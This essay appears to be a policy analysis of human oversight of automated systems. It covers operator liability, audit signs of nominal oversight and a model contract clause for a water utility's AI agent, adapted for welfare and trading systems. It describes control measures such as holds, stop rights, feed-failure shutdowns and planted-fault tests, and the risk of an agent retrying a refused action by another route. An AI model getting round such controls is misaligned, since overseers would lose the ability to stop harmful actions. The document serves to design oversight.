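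That would explain why a company might keep an overseer who never stops anything. Goldenfein also criticises the research for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments. That is a reason to be careful with the same abstract's claim that studies "consistently" find no improvement in performance, and the child welfare experts are a counterexample. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the task and the workload, and a utility can measure both.

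### Who answers for a missed fault

Suppose tank four empties into the river although the screen showed a conflicting reading from sensor 8. The provider can say that the display met the contract, and the utility can say that it trained the operator and gave her a STOP button. That leaves the operator to take the blame, because the log shows that the warning was on her screen for 90 seconds.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the human nearest to an automated system, who is blamed for its failures despite having little control over them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the technology and its makers. Lawyers also call a person who takes on legal responsibility in this way a "liability sponge".

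Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies both ideas to the Uber crash in Tempe. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had left her alone to watch a system that rarely needed her to intervene.

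Htin points out that a social worker who uses a risk-scoring tool can be blamed for ignoring the data if she overrides the tool and a child comes to harm, or for enforcing bias if she follows it and it discriminates. The water operator has a similar problem if her manager complains about every stop but expects her to catch every bad release.

US courts often judge negligence with a test under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Htin argues that this test works badly for AI oversight because nobody has defined the burden, and a court may infer after an accident that the overseer should have tried harder.

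Measurements from the control room make it possible to compare the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. Suppose the agent makes twelve bad releases a year, each costing €50,000. The operator reaches 17% of announcements too late, however hard they concentrate, so the expected loss from lateness alone is 12 × 0.17 × €50,000, or €102,000 a year. If a hold on each release would cost €20,000 a year, the utility was negligent not to add one.

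Htin would require deployers to design the work around what people can do, developers to show that their systems are robust, and both to monitor and report failures. When an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would help injured people, who can rarely prove what went wrong inside a model. The exception is a weakness because a company that can defend itself by producing the right documents has a reason to perfect the documents, and the control they describe is again accepted in place of the one in operation.

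A contract can keep responsibility with the people who set the workload. It can name the manager who decides how many announcements and other duties the operator has, and make the utility liable for any fault missed while the load was above the level at which operators passed the test. The operator should be able to pause releases by declaring herself overloaded, without having to justify it that day. The contract can also bar the utility and the provider from recovering their losses from her, unless she acted deliberately or recklessly. Without that exception, an operator who slept through her shift would have the same protection as one who missed a fault because she was reading another entry.

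For the cases in between, the utility can show the same entry, under the same load, to several other operators in the replica control room. If half of them also miss it, replacing the first operator won't solve the problem.

### Signs of paper compliance

An auditor can look for signs that the oversight exists mainly in documents. None is conclusive, because most have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
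|---|---|---|
| Operators let nearly everything through | Nearly everything is harmless; with one bad release in 8,600, a perfect operator would let through 99.99% | Compare the share of planted faults they stop |
| They respond faster than anyone could read the entry | An experienced operator looks first at the confidence field | Plant faults that show only in other fields |
| Response times cluster at one value, such as 60 seconds | The software sets a minimum | Check the settings, then ask the operators |
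| Nobody has pressed STOP for months | The agent has made no bad releases | Plant a fault, and time the valve's response in a drill |
| A manager telephones after every stop | She wants to learn from it | Interview operators privately and offer them anonymity |
| An overseer's account is active while she is on leave | Colleagues share a login | Compare the log with the staff rota |
| No seeded-fault test has ever failed | The operators are very good | Read the list of faults and find out who chose it |

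The first two signs attract the most attention and are easy to misread. A near-total approval rate is alarming when a tenth of the cases are bad, but a good operator at the utility would produce the same rate. Speed is more informative. If half the responses arrive within five seconds, the operators are not reading the entries in full. They may still be catching the faults, but only the planted faults can show whether they are.

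Workload figures can show that human review is nominal before anyone examines a decision. A Mondaq article describes a reviewer who may reject any output but has to clear several hundred by the end of the day. Reviewing 300 items in eight hours allows 96 seconds for each, assuming no breaks and no extra time to investigate doubtful ones. Another warning sign in the article is a committee that has formal authority over high-risk AI but learns of new systems only after they are running.

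### When the test shows a failure

The AI Act's fines will be too slow and uncertain to deal with a failed test at one utility. A contract can attach an immediate consequence, which should depend on the kind of failure. If operators recognise the faults but reach them too late, all twelve hourly releases that can safely wait should go on hold until the utility has fixed the workload and passed again. If operators have enough time and still don't recognise the faults, the agent should lose its authority to open those valves, because a hold won't stop operators from approving the bad releases. The agent could still recommend a release, but an engineer would have to check the tank and open the valve herself.

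Whoever can fix the cause of a failed test should bear its cost, which means the provider if the display was late or wrong and the utility if the operator had too much to do. The contract should penalise concealing a failed test more heavily than failing one. Otherwise both companies would have a reason to choose easy faults, and the auditor would have to detect this from the list of faults.

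## A model clause applied to three systems

A public buyer of AI can already start from the European Commission's template, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). Its section on human oversight repeats the five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act almost word for word. Real-time access to the system's logs is optional, and the annex for the supplier's oversight measures is blank. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the template for containing no substantive requirements of its own. A water utility that signed it without filling in the annex would have a contract with no display deadline, workload limit or test.

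The clause below illustrates what that annex could contain. It has no official standing, and its figures suit only the hypothetical water utility.

### Why the tank releases have to wait

At present, with twelve announcements an hour, the operator would reach about 17% of them too late to stop a bad release, because she would still be dealing with an earlier announcement. The clause therefore puts all twelve releases on hold until she approves them. Each valve stays closed for at least 90 seconds, as it does now, even if she approves sooner.

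On an ordinary day this adds little delay. An announcement waits 7.5 seconds on average before she gets to it, and her ten spare seconds absorb 1.9 of those, so the average release happens 5.6 seconds later than it does now. Most releases aren't delayed, and the 17% that are happen about 33 seconds later on average. Doubling the window or spacing out the announcements would add more delay, and neither would keep the valve from opening if she had fainted.

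The 90-second minimum applies even if she approves a release after ten seconds. She gains nothing by clicking quickly, and she can change her mind until the time is up. But she still has to approve about 96 releases a shift, and people who approve many requests tend to read them less carefully, so the utility has to keep testing her.

A hold also requires space to store the water. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* allows remote operation only if the distribution system has enough storage to give people time to respond to a problem and resolve it. Tank four holds 1,000 cubic metres, so at 96% full it has room for another 40. If it fills at 100 cubic metres an hour, it will overflow in 24 minutes, which is long enough to reach an engineer by telephone.

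The clause requires simple float and pressure switches, not the agent, to handle actions that can't wait, such as isolating a burst main. The switches act at fixed limits. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, warns that when AI directly influences industrial controls, problems can escalate before operators notice. It adds that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. A cautious utility could reasonably decide not to buy the agent for this reason, but the clause is written for a utility that has bought one anyway.

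### The clause

> **1. Coverage.** This clause applies to every action by the agent, or by any agent it starts, that changes a pump, valve or chemical dose or commits the utility to a purchase. A "held action" is any such action that the utility has listed as hard to reverse or has not yet classified.

The list currently covers twelve of the agent's 600 actions an hour. The main alternative, covering "the AI system" without a list, would leave the utility and the provider to argue about which actions the operator needs to see.

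> **2. Viewers.** The utility names an operator and a duty engineer for every shift, and both see each held action live. The provider receives reports of technical faults over a one-way link. Households receive a warning when their supply is likely to fail.

The Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board (2012), a body of US state and Ontario officials, similarly wants a certified operator on standby whenever an automated surface water treatment plant runs unattended. The utility could also give its regulator a permanent live feed, but nobody at the regulator would be able to stop a release.

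> **3. Content.** Each entry shows the goal, current action, target, authority used, main reason, confidence, next step and time left. The screen shows all other actions as totals for each district, with a count of actions that the agent's limits blocked.

Every operator gets the same eight fields, so an investigator can establish what was on the screen. Displaying the agent's full trace would be cheaper for the provider, but the operator couldn't read it in time.

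> **4. Delay.** Each entry appears within five seconds of the agent's announcement, even at 1,200 actions an hour. In at least 95 of 100 trials, an operator with nothing else waiting can judge the entry and stop the action within 90 seconds of the announcement. If operators can't do this, the utility lengthens the wait or stops allowing the agent to take the action.

A limit on the display alone would be easier to measure, but the provider could meet it while the operator ran out of time.

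> **5. Hold and stop.** A held action goes ahead only after 90 seconds have passed and the operator has approved it. If she has not answered after 180 seconds, the system calls the duty engineer, who can decide instead. If neither answers, the action does not happen. The operator can refuse any held action or halt the agent without asking permission, and only the duty engineer can overrule her. The agent may not attempt a refused action by another route. Float and pressure switches carry out any action that can't wait.

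If announcements arrived at random, the engineer would get about three calls every two days. If five arrived together in a storm, the operator could answer two within 180 seconds and the engineer would have to take the other three. The main alternative is to keep the present veto, under which the valve opens if nobody responds. A veto makes sense only where waiting would do more harm than a wrong action.

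> **6. Workload.** An operator receives no more than twelve announcements and alarms an hour, averaged over a month of shifts, and has no other duties while on watch. If the average is higher, the utility adds a second operator and specifies which announcements each operator answers.

The agent uses up the whole allowance, so someone else has to handle the utility's other alarms. The limit is an average because, with random arrivals at this rate, about four in ten hours would have more than twelve announcements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control room management*, a US rule for hazardous liquid pipelines, instead requires a yearly check that controllers have "sufficient time to analyze and react" to alarms. This requirement adapts better to different control rooms, but it gives inspectors no number to enforce.

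> **7. Reasons.** The screen labels every item by source: measured, recorded, rule, calculated, agent's account or summary. For each version of the model, the provider tests the agent on 100 releases, each with a planted fault. The screen shows the agent's accounts of its reasons only if they exposed the fault in at least 69 of the 100 tests.

A score of 69 gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60%, the rate at which showing a reason began to help in the earlier invented example. The utility should replace the 60% with its own figure once it has measured its operators. If the agent fails, the main reason field can still show the sensor reading and the rule. If the clause demanded "accurate explanations" instead, nobody could check whether the provider had complied.

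> **8. Feed failure.** The system sends the screen a numbered signal every five seconds. If two in a row go missing, a separate device sounds an alarm, all held actions stay on hold and the system telephones the duty engineer. After ten minutes without a feed, the agent stops, conventional controls take over and only a person can restart the agent.

By then the agent would have taken about 98 routine actions with nobody watching. The utility could let the agent continue, since those actions are easy to undo, but many small changes can add up to a large one. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and the Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board prohibits automatic restarts after a major alarm.

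> **9. Records.** Software outside the agent records every command, the readings it was based on, each entry as displayed and each button the operator presses. The agent has its own identity in the record and can't edit the record. The utility keeps its own copy for two years.

If there is one bad release a month, two years of records would cover about 24 of them, while the AI Act's six-month minimum would cover about six. Under the European Commission template, the supplier controls the logs and hands them over when the contract ends, which could be long after an accident.

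> **10. Testing.** Before the agent controls live valves, operators must stop at least 45 of 46 planted faults in a replica control room while stopping no more than 5% of harmless releases. They repeat the test during normal work every six months and after any change to the model, display or staffing. If they fail, an engineer opens the valves until they pass. For the agent's first six months, a second operator watches alongside the first. Whenever engineers change a valve or sensor, they check that the screen matches it.

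The 46-fault test takes longer than a 29-fault test with no misses allowed, but fewer good teams fail it. Wisconsin similarly requires a six-month demonstration, with a list of the alarms produced, before a surface water treatment plant can run unattended. The check on valves and sensors comes from the US pipeline rule. The alternative to these tests and checks is an ordinary audit, which the European Commission template allows once a year and after a substantial modification. A drafter who uses both should state that the tests don't count as audits.

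> **11. Responsibility.** The control room manager is responsible for workload and staffing, and the provider is responsible for late, missing or false entries. Whichever company caused a failed test pays for the next one. Neither company may recover its losses from an operator unless the operator acted deliberately or recklessly.

Making the operator "responsible for oversight" would be simpler, but she doesn't control the number of announcements or the quality of the display.

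### A welfare-eligibility system

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to check 300 claims a day, and the software proposes to refuse, cut or stop a payment in 60 of them. These decisions can wait for days, so a five-second display would achieve nothing. The claimant may also be the person most likely to notice a mistake.

For example, the software might propose a refusal because a claimant received €2,400 in March and the monthly limit is €1,500. Every record the caseworker can open confirms the payment, but only the claimant knows that it was a one-off redundancy payment, which the rules don't count. Improving the caseworker's screen wouldn't reveal this, so the clause has to name the claimant as a viewer too.

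Within one working day of the proposal, the agency would send the claimant the proposed decision, the facts and their sources, the rule, and instructions for replying. The hold would end only once a caseworker had approved the refusal, cut or stop and the claimant had replied or had ten working days to do so. Existing payments would continue in the meantime. A new claimant with no income can't easily wait two weeks, so a reply should end the waiting period early, and the agency should then have to decide within two working days. Approvals of claims would take effect immediately, with caseworkers checking a random sample.

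If a caseworker needs 30 minutes to review a proposal and consider the reply, the 60 daily proposals take 30 hours, or six hours each for five caseworkers. If the software began producing 120 proposals a day, the agency might be tempted to cut each review to 15 minutes. The clause would keep the limit at twelve proposals a day per caseworker and make the rest wait while existing payments continued. The agency would bear the cost of the backlog, which would give it a reason to slow the software down or hire more staff.

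Reviewing claims one by one would still miss some kinds of unfairness. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, part of the problem was who the algorithm flagged, and a caseworker with twelve files a day might never see the pattern. A separate team should see running totals by characteristics such as nationality, which caseworkers usually don't need on their screens.

An optional section of the European Commission template requires the supplier to help the public body explain the system's role to affected people and give them the opportunity to verify how it produced an output. The information can include source code and datasets, which few claimants could use, although their lawyers might. The welfare version of the model clause would make this help compulsory and require the explanation before the decision takes effect.

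The provision on feed failure also needs a different test of whether information has arrived, because the agency's computer might record a notice as sent when the letter is sitting in a flat the claimant has left. If a letter comes back or the online portal fails, the ten days should start again when the claimant receives the notice. To test the notices, the agency could give volunteers an invented claimant's papers and a notice containing one false fact, then count how many find the error. To test caseworkers, it could give them invented claims with planted errors, so that no real person loses money.

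The clause should forbid the agency from refusing or stopping a benefit because of a fraud score alone, because a claimant can dispute a payment or an address but not a score of "83% risk". The agency might still use the score to choose claims for investigation if the separate team checks which claimants it selects.

### A high-speed trading system

A trading algorithm that sends 2,000 orders a second will send 10,000 before an alert with a five-second delay appears, and 120,000 if the trader takes another 55 seconds to stop it. Nobody can review those orders one by one, and holding each one for review would make the strategy unworkable. The trader can still review the algorithm's trading limits, its running totals, and any request to restart it after a stop.

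The hold therefore applies before the first order and after an automatic stop. The European Commission's trading rule already requires a similar hold. A firm must count how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy and, after a set number of repetitions, disable the system until a designated employee re-enables it. Other controls block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, or limit the number of messages. A firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

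A simple calculation shows whether a human stop is fast enough:

possible loss before a person acts = loss per second × response time in seconds

Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a 60-second response would cost about $10 million, and the five seconds allowed for the alert would cost more than $800,000. If a firm could afford to lose only $1 million, software would have to stop the algorithm automatically. The firm might set the stop at a loss of $500,000, because positions it can't sell immediately may go on losing money.

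The trader and an independent risk employee would see positions, losses and order counts beside their limits, instead of eight fields for each order. The European Commission rule requires firms to check the totals by comparing their own records with those of trading venues, brokers and others, in real time where those parties supply the data in real time. This comparison checks what the trading screen shows, as the valve's sensor does for the water operator's screen. The rule also requires that shutting down an algorithm not create disorderly trading, so the firm needs a plan for the positions the algorithm leaves open.

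Ten seconds without a feed would be too long here. The system could send its signal every second and stop sending new orders after two missed signals. Tests would use a simulated market at twice the usual load. They should include a request to restart an algorithm that is still faulty, because staff at Knight increased the losses when they intervened.

The clause should require a firm to trade more slowly if its limits can't keep a sudden loss to an amount the firm can bear. It should forbid any strategy whose exposure the firm can't calculate in real time, because neither the staff nor the automatic stop would have a reliable total to act on. It should also prohibit the algorithm from changing its own limits.

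### What carries over

| Provision | Water agent | Welfare software | Trading algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Twelve hard-to-reverse actions an hour | 60 proposed refusals, cuts or stops a day | Limits, totals, alerts and restarts |
| Viewers | Operator and duty engineer | Caseworker and claimant; a separate team for totals | Trader and independent risk staff |
| Content | Eight fields | Proposed decision, facts, sources, rule and how to reply | Positions, losses and order counts beside limits |
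| Delay | Five seconds | One working day | Five seconds for an alert; automatic limits act first |
| Hold | At least 90 seconds, and until approval | Until a caseworker approves and the claimant has replied or had ten working days | Before the first order and after an automatic stop |
| Workload | Twelve announcements and alarms an hour | Twelve proposals a day for each caseworker | Twelve alerts an hour, unless tests support more |
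| Feed failure | Agent stops after ten minutes | The ten days start again | New orders stop after two missed signals |

The provisions on reasons, records and responsibility apply to all three systems almost unchanged. Each organisation needs to label where information came from, keep a record that the system can't edit, and avoid blaming an employee for a workload that a manager set. Records may need to be kept longer where trading or benefits law requires it. The pass mark of 45 out of 46 can stay the same, but the planted faults have to be specific to each job.

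### Compared with Article 14 and SB 833

Under Article 14 alone, a provider could use the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to dispute almost every figure in the clause, but it can dispute much less once it has signed the contract.

California's SB 833, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, required prior approval of every action but let an agency's own staff waive that approval. The model clause requires approval for only twelve actions an hour, but it doesn't let the utility waive it.

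A legislature could require each organisation to state its own intervention window, measure how long its overseers need, and show by testing that they can act in time. Neither Article 14 nor SB 833 requires this. The law couldn't sensibly specify 90 seconds for every organisation, because it would also cover banks, dams and hospitals.
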